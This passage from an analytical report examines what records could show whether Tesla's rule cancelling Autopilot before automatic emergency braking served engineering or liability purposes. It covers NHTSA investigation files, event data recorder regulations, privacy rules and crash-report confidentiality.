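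The reason for the cancellation rule could therefore already be in NHTSA's files. But Tesla could have argued that a rule about whether AEB or cruise control has priority was outside the request. NHTSA specifically asked Tesla to justify the timing of its warnings to inattentive drivers, including any studies it had relied on, but made no such request about the timing of aborts.

An early requirement that cruise control release the brakes to automatic emergency braking would be good evidence for the artifact reading, if it were supported by an analysis of what could go wrong when both systems gave commands. The liability-shield reading would need something like an email asking for Autopilot to be off before the airbag module activates. A record of engineers proposing to keep lane steering on during emergency braking, and managers refusing because of lawsuits, would be even stronger evidence.

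Not finding such an email would prove less, since people who want to hide a motive tend not to write it down. Tesla can also withhold communications with its lawyers, though NHTSA's letter requires it to list each one with its date, subject, sender and recipients. If the list showed that lawyers discussed the cancellation rule shortly before its release, that would hint at gaming, but lawyers also review safety features for many ordinary reasons.

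Records from when Tesla wrote the rule would be better evidence than testimony given years later in a lawsuit, because witnesses would know how each answer could hurt the company. Tesla may also have had more than one motive: an engineer may have proposed the rule to stop the controllers from conflicting, and a lawyer may have liked it because it would help in court. In that case, looking for a single true reason would be misleading, and a more useful question would be whether Tesla would have adopted the rule without the legal benefit.

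### Who holds the data

| Record | What it could show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's main log | Autopilot and AEB states, driver inputs, faults | Tesla, with part available to the owner |
| Event data recorder | Speed, accelerator, brake and sometimes steering | The owner or lessee, with legal exceptions |
| Federal crash reports | Whether the system was engaged within 30 seconds | NHTSA publishes them, apart from redacted fields |
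| NHTSA's investigation files | Crash data, reasons for changes, depositions | NHTSA, which keeps confidential parts private |
| Research recordings | Ordinary takeovers and near misses | The research teams, some of whom publish them |

US regulations standardise the contents of only one of these devices, the event data recorder. NHTSA's newest rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), extends the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from 2 readings a second to 10. The rule covers seven signals: speed, accelerator or throttle, brake, engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering. Only the first three are compulsory, and none shows whether driver assistance was on. Supporters of the rule, including safety groups, insurers and the NTSB, had recommended that NHTSA consider additions such as data on driver assistance.

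The timing is also too imprecise to place an abort within the last second. Under the rule, a reading labelled one second before impact may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and impact itself, a range longer than the interval in dispute. Even with perfect labels, ten readings a second would often fail to show whether the driver's action or the switch-off came first, because the median gap between them was 0.08 seconds in the takeovers Wang and Zhou studied.

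Recording the status of driver assistance would take little memory. NHTSA estimates that 20 seconds at the new rate means 201 readings of each signal, at about one byte each. It put the cost of the whole upgrade at $0.87 to $2.20 a car. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, warned that some carmakers might stop recording driver-assistance status to make room for the newly required data. NHTSA replied that most of the needed memory could come from software changes or cheap hardware, and that carmakers would have more time.

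NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) has since extended carmakers' deadlines again. A quarter of a large maker's new cars with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. The requirements apply only to cars that have a recorder, and the law doesn't require makers to fit one.

In the same rule, NHTSA declined to adopt an engineering standard for recorders that mark whether a human or a machine is driving. That standard covers Levels 3 to 5, so it wouldn't have applied to Autopilot, which is Level 2. China's mandatory standard for recording automated driving, GB 44497-2024, also applies only to Level 3 and above. Neither standard would settle an argument about a Level 2 car, for which the useful record is what the assistance was doing.

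Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Researchers can use the data for traffic safety if they don't disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number. The log that records Autopilot's state is more useful, but owners and their lawyers depend mostly on Tesla for it.

Companies may request confidentiality for only three fields in the federal crash reports: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system is designed for, and the written account of the crash. Researchers would need the version to compare software from before and after a rule change. The time and cause of an abort would most naturally appear in the written account. NHTSA can reject confidentiality requests, and it tells companies to keep them narrow.

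The order lasts three years from April 2025. Unless NHTSA extends it, it will expire in April 2028, five months before the first cars have to meet the new recorder rule.

NHTSA could probably run much of the first test with data it already has. If Tesla answered the 2022 letter in full, the agency has the timing of AEB and the driver's inputs for every crash on its list. It must also have had abort times to calculate its average. A table with one row per crash, listing the abort interval, the last event before the abort and the firmware version, would fit on one page and need not identify any driver.
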